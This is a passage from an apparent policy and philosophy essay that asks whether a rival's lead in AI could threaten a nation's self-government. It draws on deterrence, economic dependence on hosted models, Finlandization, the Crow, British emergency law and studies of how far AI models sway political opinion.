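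Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the scores in the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the prize is less certain, and the score for each country when both race from 2 to 1, because of the risks. Each country still scores 3 if both hold back, and a country that holds back while its rival races still scores 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back (3) and more if the rival races (1 rather than 0).

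Their conclusion therefore depends on their further claim that restraint makes a rival less likely to race. The scores are only meant to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real quantities gives a rough sense of how much American restraint would have to influence China. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, and would race with probability *r* if it didn't. Racing then scores 1 for the United States, and holding back scores 3 × (1 − *r*), so holding back is better if *r* is less than two-thirds. That threshold would be lower for a government that thought foreign rule much worse than its score of 0 suggests, and higher for one that thought losing control of AI much worse than its score suggests.

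### Winning a war and dictating to a country

An AI lead could change the outcome of wars long before it allowed anyone to dictate to a nuclear power. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. Better AI might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could lose that war and a lot of influence in Asia without China gaining any say in American law. The table shows how the danger varies with a country's protection.

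| Country that falls behind | If second strikes still work | If AI defeats second strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Large nuclear power, such as the United States or China | May lose wars over distant or less vital interests | Could face demands about its own government |
| Small nuclear power, such as North Korea | Still dangerous to invade, but with fewer weapons to hide | Would probably lose its protection first |
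| Ally of a nuclear power, such as Japan | Depends on whether its ally would risk its own cities | Could no longer rely on its ally's nuclear threat |
| No nuclear weapons or treaty ally, such as Ukraine | Open to conquest by a stronger army | Little change, since it had no such protection |

A richer state with better weapons can still take territory from countries in the bottom row, but AI would not necessarily make that easy. Fearon guesses that it will favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground while machines watch and aim at them. Conquerors also have to govern, and Winter-Levy notes that the United States failed to impose its preferences on either Vietnam or the Taliban despite unquestioned technological superiority. An occupier with AI-run surveillance and policing might do better, but nobody has tried it on a hostile population of that size.

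American allies are in a more uncertain position. Japan relies on an American promise to defend it, but keeping that promise could expose American cities to retaliation, and the United States cares less about Japan's independence than the Japanese do. A Chinese lead in AI might make the promise look riskier to keep, even if China could not weaken the American ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

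The countries with the most to fear from another country's AI lead are therefore mostly not in the race. Taiwan could make a much stronger case than the United States that a Chinese lead threatens its self-government. An American advocate could argue for racing on Taiwan's behalf, which is a more serious argument than one about American rank. But a hurried American project that lost control of its AI would endanger the Taiwanese too, and there are ways to help them that don't carry that risk. Fearon recommends putting American and allied missiles in the region on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers to make them harder to destroy, and says this would work even with current technology.

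## Whether economic dependence on a rival's AI could end self-government

Nuclear weapons offer little protection against economic pressure, so a state with an AI lead might try to dominate its rivals through trade. If that worked, a rival could become a satellite state without a war.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the analysis speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

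When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. Davidson thinks AGI could change this if it automated physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on more chips and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so a large economy would pull away from a small one. His formula is

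*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, and *k* is 0.0005. The country grows at 3 per cent a year to begin with, and the rest of the world at 2 per cent. After 30 years the outputs are 600 and 100, so the country's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. Three years later its share is 98 per cent. A few months after that, the formula gives it an infinite output, so the formula can only describe the period before physical limits slow things down.

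Davidson considers several objections. Countries trade, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow a leader that had less than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, but he thinks AI could plausibly raise its share above half, and together with its allies it already has more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level, though a leader whose economy was doubling every year might accept that. Members of a winning bloc might also worry that some of them would later shut out the others.

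The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Followers can copy the leader's models, and they can also buy its robots and take them apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, so an American system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks an American-led bloc is most likely to attempt this, against authoritarian countries.

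A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that an intelligence explosion would outrun leaks and spying, which happen at a human pace. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it, which is a lot to assume about its neighbours.

Most economists expect much less growth from AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) includes, among others, a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI will add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and an estimate of 2.8 points by three academic economists. In a RAND model, adopting AI agents adds 3.8 points.

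### Ten to one

Growth of 30 per cent a year, ten times the average since 1900, is the benchmark for "explosive growth" in Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and one grows at 30 per cent a year while the other grows at 3 per cent. After ten years the ratio between them is

1.30¹⁰ / 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 13.8 / 1.34 ≈ 10.3.

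If the faster country's annual growth rose by only RAND's 3.8 percentage points, its economy would be about 1.4 times the size of the other country's after ten years, and would take more than 60 years to become ten times the size.

A country whose slower growth left its economy a tenth the size of its rival's would not necessarily lose its independence. The American economy is roughly 11 to 14 times the size of Canada's, depending on how one adjusts for prices, and Canadians govern themselves. They have a public health system quite unlike their neighbour's, and they stayed out of the Iraq war in 2003. Iceland also governs itself, though it has no army and the American economy is several hundred times the size of its own.

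Canada has kept its self-government partly because American governments have mostly wanted trade and military cooperation from it, and could get both without running the country. Canada can also hurt American companies and consumers by restricting trade. Lately the American government has been less friendly. *Why PM Carney's trip to Europe this week* (Aiello, 2026) reported in September that trade talks had stalled and that President Trump was still musing about making all of North America US territory. Prime Minister Mark Carney responded by seeking closer ties with Europe, which a satellite state could not have done.

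The comparison is imperfect because Canada's economy is smaller than America's mainly because Canada has fewer people, and Canadians are nearly as rich as Americans. In the example, if the two populations were equal, people in the slower country would end up with a tenth of the income of people in the faster one. They would still be about a third richer than when they started (if their population hadn't grown), but their best engineers might emigrate and their companies would look cheap to foreign buyers.

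For a gap like this to end self-government, the richer country would have to use its wealth to control the poorer one. It could buy weapons. If both countries spent 3 per cent of their output on defence, the richer one would have ten times the other's military budget, which would matter a great deal to a country without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally. But if the poorer country were conquered, it would have lost self-government to military force rather than to the economic gap alone.

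The richer country could also buy influence. Suppose election campaigns in the poorer country cost 0.1 per cent of its output. A rival with an economy ten times larger could match that spending with 0.01 per cent of its own output, and might buy newspapers and large employers as well. Davidson wonders whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's physical capital. A legislature can ban foreign donations and limit foreign ownership, but only while most of its members don't depend on the foreign money. This kind of control is probably the hardest to notice, because elections go on as before.

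The remaining possibility is that the richer country controls something the poorer one can't do without, and AI could become such a thing.

### Leverage over a model's users

TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who described in 2019 how states use economic networks as weapons. Much of the world's business passes through a few hubs, such as the dollar clearing system and the largest cloud providers. A government with power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off particular users. With AI, the government might also be able to change what users get, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can alter the model's behaviour without telling its customers.

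The United States has shown how quickly access to AI can be cut off. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day, leaving its other models available.

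Access returned at the end of the month. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He may only have meant better protection against hackers. Still, foreign customers got back a product that the US government had approved with its own interests in mind.

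The episode is weak evidence of economic coercion. Washington gave security reasons for the order and does not appear to have demanded anything from other governments in return for lifting it. The order also cut off American customers, which a government trying to put pressure on foreigners would want to avoid. But a government that can switch off a model for security reasons can also do it to coerce other countries.

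Data gives a supplier a less visible kind of power. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. This precaution is reasonable, but if a foreign ministry used such a model to draft its negotiating positions, another government that could obtain the supplier's records would know those positions in advance.

All of this applies to hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers. It mostly doesn't apply to open-weight models once users have downloaded the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to their own machines.

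| What the supplier can do | Hosted model | Downloaded weights | Imported chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the user | Yes, within hours | No, but it can withhold later versions | It can stop new sales, but chips already installed normally keep working |
| Change the model's behaviour | Yes, at any time | No, but the model may have had hidden flaws from the start | No |
| See the user's data | Yes | No, if the user controls the servers | Not normally |

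A country that relies on downloaded model weights falls behind if the supplier stops releasing new ones. How much this matters depends on what the models are used for. An old model can keep answering customers' questions for years, but one that protects a bank from hackers may be inadequate within months if the hackers have a newer model.

### Chinese models in American companies

American politicians have begun to worry about this kind of dependence in their own country. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove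 it and similar Chinese equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models would also take years and cost taxpayers billions.

The companies' own evidence is much less alarming. Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but it runs them on servers in the United States. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, and both already have the software, so China would have trouble pressuring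 them.

The report does identify some real risks. One is that users may not know which model they are running. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only when an independent developer discovered it. Another is that a model may have hidden flaws. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions independent research, cited in the report, which found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts touched on politically sensitive topics. A flaw like that stays in the weights after download, without any further action by Beijing.

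Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which suggests that at least some people in China want to make it hard for foreign users to leave. So far, most of DoorDash's uses look fairly easy to move to another supplier.

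The report makes a good case for checking where models come from, keeping Chinese ones out of power stations and building American alternatives. It doesn't show that the United States is close to losing its self-government. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had attributed the inquiry to American fear of losing "sci-tech hegemony". That explanation is self-serving, but "hegemony" is a more accurate word than "independence" for what Chinese models currently threaten.

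### Countries that depend on America

Other countries' worries about American AI are more serious, because they have fewer alternatives. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the European Union's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 per cent, and argues that states without advanced models of their own will have to choose between "dependency" and "weakness".

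The G7 summit in France opened three days after the June order. Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron called the American decision "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. *World leaders want American AI* quotes his complaint that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, and says that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared the concern. Macron also pointed out that cutting off access would hurt the American companies.

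Carney had described the general problem in a January speech, printed in full in the World Economic Forum's *Davos 2026* (2026). He said that a middle power negotiating alone with a hegemon accepts what it is offered, and he called this "the performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". He wanted democracies to cooperate on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies with the largest data centres. In November Canada's AI minister visited Berlin to advance what Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) calls "AI sovereignty".

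Some analysts expect much harsher pressure. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with Tom Reed, doubts that a country without access to the best AI could still count as sovereign once AI is central to every economy. If the dominant power wanted its land, a military base or a resource, the country would have little to bargain with. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes how a great power could build a sphere of influence by trading exclusive access to its AI for other countries' resources and factories. Chatham House warns that a country aligned with an AI superpower may have to adopt the superpower's standards and regulations even when its own people would prefer others. That is closer to losing self-government than a two-week shutdown is, because it would let a foreign government shape domestic law.

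How likely a country is to lose self-government this way depends largely on the "frontier premium", the term Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues use in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) for the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap ones. If the gap is small, a country that loses access to the best American model can use something nearly as good. If it is large and progress is fast, Washington has the means and the motive to restrict access. In that case, they advise middle powers to control a part of the supply chain that the United States needs. The Netherlands already does, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to the most advanced chip factories.

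### When lost income becomes lost self-government

Every country gives way to foreign pressure sometimes, and a poorer country does so more often. A test for self-government has to separate this ordinary weakness from subordination. Four questions seem to capture most of the difference:

- Can the state still set and collect its own taxes?
- Can it pass and enforce laws that the stronger state dislikes?
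- Can its people change their rulers without the stronger state's consent?
- Can it refuse a demand about any of these things at a bearable cost?

Britain passes this test after Suez, because it gave up a foreign war but kept all its domestic powers. Qing China fails because it lost control over its tariffs and jurisdiction over foreigners. The last question is the most important for AI, since a satellite state may keep its parliament and tax office and still be unable to refuse the dominant state's demands. Carney made a similar point when he said that sovereignty would increasingly depend on "the ability to withstand pressure".

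A rough calculation shows what refusal might cost. Let *a* be the share of a country's output that depends on a foreign supplier's AI, and *s* the share of that work which substitutes could take over at once. A cut-off then costs

*a* × (1 − *s*)

of output. Suppose, with invented figures, that *a* is 20 per cent. If open models could do 80 per cent of the work, the country would lose 4 per cent of its output, which is a bad recession. If they could do only 20 per cent of it, the loss would be 16 per cent, which is a depression, and few elected governments would choose that to protect one law. The loss should shrink as companies find replacements, so a country that can hold out for a year is in a much stronger position than one that can't. Money is also only part of the cost, since hospitals or power grids that relied on the supplier might fail on the first day.

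At present, a great power could easily keep governing itself if a rival led in AI. If China took the lead tomorrow, the United States would still have its own models and chips, the weights of Chinese models that its companies had already downloaded, and the world's largest economy. China has already faced something like this test, since the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Its models have stayed fairly close to the best anyway, and the Communist Party has not changed its laws or its leaders to get more chips. To lose self-government this way, a great power would have to let its own AI industry collapse, run its economy on a rival's hosted models, and have no comparable alternative. That would take years, and its government would have many chances to stop it.

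A small state could lose its self-government much sooner. A country of two million people might use one American company's hosted model to collect taxes, run hospitals and defend its networks, while making nothing the United States needs. It could still hold elections and pass budgets, but its government might have to repeal a privacy law or lease out a harbour if Washington threatened to switch off the model. Giving way once would not make the country a satellite. If it gave way whenever Washington objected to a law or a minister, it would have lost its self-government without any use of force.

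A small state can best protect itself by avoiding dependence on a rival's AI. It can keep a downloaded model ready for essential services, buy from more than one supplier and hold its most sensitive data at home. A CFR article suggests that most countries are unlikely to achieve much AI sovereignty and need assured access instead. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful about what middle powers could do together, though none of them alone can match the United States or China. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build advanced models of their own for about $500 billion over four years.

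A government that could take these measures would have a weak claim to be in a supreme emergency, and the United States can take all of them. An American victory in the race would not help the small state much, because that state depends on the United States.

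## Whether a way of life can be lost without conquest

A small country that depends on another state's AI could lose control of its government without a war. Some people fear a subtler loss, in which a country keeps its government but its people come to think and live as a stronger state would like. In his 1988 lecture, Walzer allows for something similar. He mentions "the coercive transformation of their way of life" as a way of replacing a community, besides killing or removing its people. This implies that a community can end while all its members are still alive.

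Much depends on what counts as "coercive". An outside power may force a people to change by banning its religion or taking its children away. It may instead apply pressure, for example by threatening a tariff until newspapers soften their tone. Or the people may change on their own, either because they prefer something new or because they drift into it as the young leave the villages and the old language loses its speakers.

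Only forced change clearly fits Walzer's phrase. In his 1980 reply to his critics, Walzer says that a people expresses its inherited culture through political forms that "are never entirely worked out in a single generation". He adds that no people has ever chosen its institutions freely, at a single moment, from the full range of alternatives. Change in itself can't threaten such a community, because it continues partly by each generation revising what it inherits. Walzer objects to outsiders doing the revising. He thinks that even when a revolution would be justified, a foreign army that brings it about overrides the people's natural "slowness" to abandon their old constitution and ignores their loyalties.

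Drift, or change that nobody forces, is the easiest kind of change to rule out as a supreme emergency. In a 1990 essay, Walzer observes that liberals and social democrats alike are committed to economic growth and have to cope with the uprooted social forms it produces. If weaker communities were enough for a supreme emergency, every country with a growing economy would be in one. People who give up their clubs and churches to spend their evenings with chatbots may come to regret it, but nobody has coerced them, so this isn't a supreme emergency either.

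One might reply that a disaster is just as bad if nobody intends it. Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, imagines that a deadly new flu is about to emerge among poor farmers because they live so close to their pigs and ducks. The farmers don't know this, there is no time to explain, and the only way to save everyone else is to isolate them or force them to take drugs that are sometimes lethal. Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine could be stretched to cover this case, since a plague can destroy a community as an army can, though he doubts that the doctrine is defensible at all. His example shows at most that an emergency can arise without an enemy. The flu would still kill very large numbers of people soon, whereas a slow change of habits kills nobody and leaves people time to argue about it and change course.

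Pressure from a much stronger neighbor is harder to judge. Its effects were very different for the Crow and the Finns.

### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, organized their life in the nineteenth century around hunting buffalo and fighting the Lakota and other rivals. A warrior won honour by "counting coup", for instance by touching an armed enemy with a stick. He could also plant the stick in the ground during a battle and refuse to retreat past it. The American philosopher Jonathan Lear, in *Radical Hope* (2006), argues that almost everything the Crow did drew its meaning from hunting and war, including cooking a meal, which helped somebody prepare for one or the other.

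By the mid-1880s the buffalo had gone, the United States had stopped wars between tribes, and the Crow were living on a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, later told his biographer that his people's hearts then fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened", though he farmed and travelled to Washington many times to defend Crow land. Lear suggests he may have meant that the things that used to count as events no longer could. If the government had only banned coup-sticks, a brave man could have defied the ban. But without war, planting a stick in the ground was no longer an act of courage, whether or not it was allowed, and a young man could not even try and fail to be a warrior.

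The United States never conquered the Crow in a war. They were its allies, and Crow scouts rode with Custer before the Battle of the Little Bighorn in 1876. But the government still coerced them in many ways, and although they could bargain over some of its measures, they could not refuse them. It had recognized more than 30 million acres as Crow land in 1851, then reduced this to about 8 million in 1868 and later to little more than 2 million. In 1883 it made traditional ceremonies such as the sun dance a punishable offence on reservations. Officials also sent Crow children to boarding schools to learn American ways.

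The Crow nevertheless survived as a people. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that the elders took to mean that the buffalo would disappear and that the Crow should imitate the chickadee, which listens and learns from others. He urged his people to cooperate and get an education, and they kept part of their homeland. In 1941 they took up the sun dance again, learning it from the Shoshone because their own version had lapsed.

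It is unclear whether the old Crow community ended and another replaced it, or one community survived a catastrophe, and Walzer doesn't settle this in his lecture. Either way, the Crow's experience is the best evidence that losing a way of life can be as terrible as he says, even without a massacre.

AI could conceivably make other practices meaningless in a similar way. If machines did all the work, it might become as hard to be a good provider as it was for a young Crow to be a warrior. But this could happen whichever country built the machines, so it is a poor reason for one country to build them first.

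### Finland beside the Soviet Union

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944. It lost about a tenth of its territory but escaped occupation. In a 1948 treaty it promised to fight Germany or any German ally that attacked the Soviet Union through Finland, with Soviet help if necessary. For the next four decades Finnish governments took great care not to offend Moscow. West Germans coined the word "Finlandization" for this kind of deference.

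Some of Finland's deference to the Soviet Union affected its domestic politics. In 1958 the Soviet Union disliked a new Finnish coalition under Karl-August Fagerholm, so it recalled its ambassador and suspended trade talks, and Fagerholm's government resigned within months. In 1961, shortly before a Finnish presidential election, the Soviet Union sent a note proposing military consultations, and the main challenger to President Urho Kekkonen then withdrew. In 1973 the Finnish parliament extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election, partly to reassure the Soviet Union while Finland made a trade agreement with Western Europe.

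Finns also censored themselves. Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Finnish publisher turned down *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet camps, and the Finnish translation first came out in Sweden.

Finland did not keep its self-government fully intact, because a people whose neighbour can bring down a cabinet cannot freely change its rulers. Whether a people can do so was one of the questions that separated ordinary weakness from subordination in the case of economic dependence. But Finns still held competitive parliamentary elections, kept independent courts and private farms, and built a welfare state much like Sweden's. They also recovered quickly when Soviet power collapsed, and did not have to relearn how to run elections. Finland replaced the 1948 treaty in January 1992, joined the European Union in 1995 and joined NATO in 2023.

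Force explains only part of the difference between the two cases. The United States used its power to control where the Crow lived, how they worshipped and who taught their children. Moscow's power over Finland was mostly a background threat, but a real one, and the Finns remembered two wars with the Soviet Union.

Whether the loss can be reversed also matters, though people can judge this only afterwards. A Finn in 1975 could not have known that the Soviet Union would dissolve 16 years later.

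The most useful test is whether the members of a community can still decide for themselves. Finns could debate how far to defer, criticize their leaders for going too far, and change course when circumstances allowed. The Crow could not choose whether to adapt, though they had some say in how. Walzer similarly argues that economically dependent states "can dramatically alter the conditions of their dependence", citing Yugoslavia after 1945, Cuba from 1960 and Iran in the late 1970s. In his view, an internal decision can turn a country around in a way that no foreign decision can, except a decision to invade.

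Self-censorship is worrying for the same reason. A people can hardly reconsider a policy if its newspapers won't discuss the policy's faults, so years of deference can wear away its ability to decide. Finland evidently did not lose that ability.

### "The life of the nation"

Governments can also damage a way of life while defending it. Britain's highest court considered this danger in December 2004, in a case about terrorism suspects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament had let a minister detain foreign suspects indefinitely without trial if Britain could not deport them. The suspects could go free by leaving the country, but that might mean returning to a place where they risked torture, as *Lord Hoffmann on detention without trial (2005)* (2011) explains.

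The European Convention on Human Rights forbids detention of this kind. A state may suspend some of its obligations in a war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The judges therefore had to consider whether there was such an emergency and whether Britain needed this law.

Most of the judges deferred to the government on whether there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, reasoned that the more purely political a question is, the smaller the role a court should have in answering it. But eight of the nine judges ruled against the government. According to LCCSA's *A (FC) & ORS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention because it was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality or immigration status. British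 citizens could be just as dangerous, and the government had dealt with the threat from them without detaining them on suspicion.

Lord Hoffmann alone held that there was no such emergency. He took the life of the nation to mean "a people living in accordance with its traditional laws and political values" (quoted in The Dish's *Quote for the Day*, 2006), and he thought terrorists could kill many people without endangering that. He said that Britain's survival against Hitler had "hung in the balance", but he had no doubt that it would survive al-Qaeda (Bertram, *The real threat to the life of the nation*, 2004). He thought the real threat came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these".

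Under Hoffmann's definition, a foreign power that made Britain abandon its laws and political values would threaten the nation's life even if it killed nobody. But the danger has to be to those institutions as a whole, and fear and loss of life are not enough. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights sided with the majority in the case, saying it had previously accepted emergencies that put state institutions in much less danger than Hoffmann required.

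He probably exaggerated the danger from the law. The court's declaration did not itself free anyone, but *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), a journal note on the ruling, describes how the declaration led Parliament to replace the detention power in March 2005. The British could still decide, which is the test that separates Finland from the Crow, though the detained men had by then spent up to three years in prison.

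Abraham Lincoln had taken nearly the opposite view. A lecture published by the Gifford Lectures cites his 1863 letter defending the suspension of habeas corpus and the detention of draft opponents as an example of the argument that a democracy may limit rights in an emergency to protect the majority. Lincoln was confident that Americans would take their liberties back after the war. He compared the fear that they wouldn't to the idea that a sick man given drugs to make him vomit might keep wanting them after he recovered. He was largely right, and during the war he held a presidential election that he at one point expected to lose.

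A government that declared an emergency over AI might well get the same deference as the British government did, because judges know even less about Chinese laboratories than about terrorist cells. But a court could accept the emergency and still strike down a measure taken in response. Even in a lawful emergency, the Convention forbids torture, slavery, and killing outside lawful acts of war. This kind of emergency is therefore much easier to establish than Walzer's, and it permits much less.

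The philosopher Tom Sorell argues in *Emergencies in Sober Hobbesianism* that an emergency law should deal with a threat that ordinary law can't, treat equally dangerous people alike, and include a way back to normal, such as a time limit. He prefers laws that a legislature has debated in calm times, after hearing from both security experts and defenders of human rights. He also argues that talk of a "war on terror" doesn't prove there is an emergency, just as declaring war on gangs wouldn't. This argument is a good answer to the American military's instruction to weigh AI risks as if the country were at war.

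The American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models does badly on one of these tests. It distinguished people by nationality, although an American hacker can misuse a model just as well as a foreign one. But losing access to software for two weeks is a far smaller harm than prison.

Other measures would come closer to suspending what they are meant to protect. Keeping Chinese models out of power stations leaves everyone free to read what they like, but forbidding citizens to download them at all, to protect free debate from Chinese censorship, would itself be censorship. A secret programme that put superintelligence under a president's sole control would be much worse. Lincoln's confidence was reasonable because courts and voters could end the emergency, and such a programme could take that ability away from them.

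### How far AI models change political opinions

A rival's lead in AI could affect a people's way of life without conquest most directly through the political influence of its models. There is good evidence that Chinese models censor answers about Chinese politics. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate.

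The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The centre is hardly neutral, but its finding agrees with Pan and Xu's.

American models have slants too. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. People saw most of the models as leaning left, but less so when the models were prompted to be neutral. This slant differs from the Chinese refusals, which can hide that an event took place. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while American companies mostly choose their own standards. Washington still has some influence, since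 a July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only models that meet the order's definition of ideological neutrality.

Experiments show that a model's political slant can affect what people think. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Americans discuss political questions with a model that the researchers had secretly told to lean liberal or conservative. People moved towards the model's position even when it conflicted with their own party's.

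In larger experiments, researchers told models to persuade people. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, though the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found smaller effects in the United States before the 2024 presidential election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about ten points.

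These are large effects for a short conversation, and they could matter in an election. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tenth of voters talked to a slanted model and one in 25 of those switched candidates. Then 0.4 per cent of all voters would change sides, which would move the gap between the two candidates by 0.8 percentage points. Several recent presidential elections have been closer than that in the deciding states.

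Even so, this is far from coercion. The participants could disagree with the model, ask a different one or close the window. Most still held their original view at the end, though less firmly. Real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and those campaigns can use persuasive models too. Walzer accepts that states may try to influence one another, so a foreign model that promotes its government's policies is closer to a foreign radio station than to an invasion.

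The comparison with radio fails if the influence is hidden. Listeners to Radio Moscow knew who was speaking, but someone using a shopping assistant or a coding tool may not know that it runs on a Chinese model, or that anyone has adjusted its political slant. That is a good reason to require companies to disclose which models they use.

The extreme case would resemble the Swedish chemical in Walzer's Algerian example, which changed people's politics without violence and left them with no sense of loss. To come close, a foreign state would need to control most of what a population reads and hears, hide that it was doing so, and keep out every competing source. The people would then be unable to notice or reverse what had happened. No study shows anything like this. A country with several independent models and a free press would be hard to manipulate so completely, even if a rival's models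 were the best.

### Whose way of life it is

People in the same country live in different ways, so a leader who promises to defend "our way of life" may be defending only the majority's. Sorell (2013) discusses minorities in *Walzer on Community and Emergency* and finds Walzer's position unacceptable because it is too sympathetic to attachments to ways of life, including highly illiberal ones. Marshall's interview with Sorell, *Innocent Descartes and Sober Hobbes*, gives the example of locally accepted unequal roles for men and women. On Sorell's reading, Walzer would let a government fight a war, or do terrible things in an emergency, to preserve such roles.

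Sorell sees a resemblance between Walzer's view and that of Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party and believed that a state exists to realize its people's values, if necessary by fighting to the death. He grants that Walzer would never welcome a dictator. Sorell's own view is much stricter, and allows violence only in defence against a threat to biological life, not to a way of life. He calls attachments that people would kill or die for "fundamentalist", and wants institutions that teach people to question them.

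This would remove the majority's excuse, but it would have a serious drawback. The Crow's loss, however complete, would give them no right to use force as long as nobody threatened to kill them.

Walzer has grounds for a reply. If he values a community only for the sake of its individual members, as Reiner argues, members of minorities count too. In the 1980 article, the right to a state of one's own holds against foreigners, while the rights to political and civil liberty hold against one's own officials. A government that represses a minority therefore can't answer the minority's complaints by citing its own rights against invaders. According to a Carnegie Council article, Walzer also sees ethnic and cultural groups that share a state as one collective, which has to cope with conflicting ways of life. Members of a minority with no just claim to a state of their own therefore belong, along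 with the majority, to the community whose future is at stake.

Under apartheid, South Africa's government insisted that black people were a separate nation with no claim to full citizenship. Walzer thinks this turned an internal revolution into a struggle for national liberation, which foreigners might rightly support. By the same reasoning, a people whom the state treats as outsiders could face its own emergency, in which the state is the threat.

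The reply works better for shared institutions than for customs. Courts and elections can serve a minority as well as a majority if the minority has real access to them. A religion or a set of family roles may belong to only some citizens, and Walzer asks foreigners to presume that a government fits its people without checking whether its minorities agree. Someone who fears a rival's AI would therefore have a stronger case if they named the institutions it would destroy instead of appealing to "the American way of life", which is too vague and which American officials were imposing on the Crow in the 1880s.
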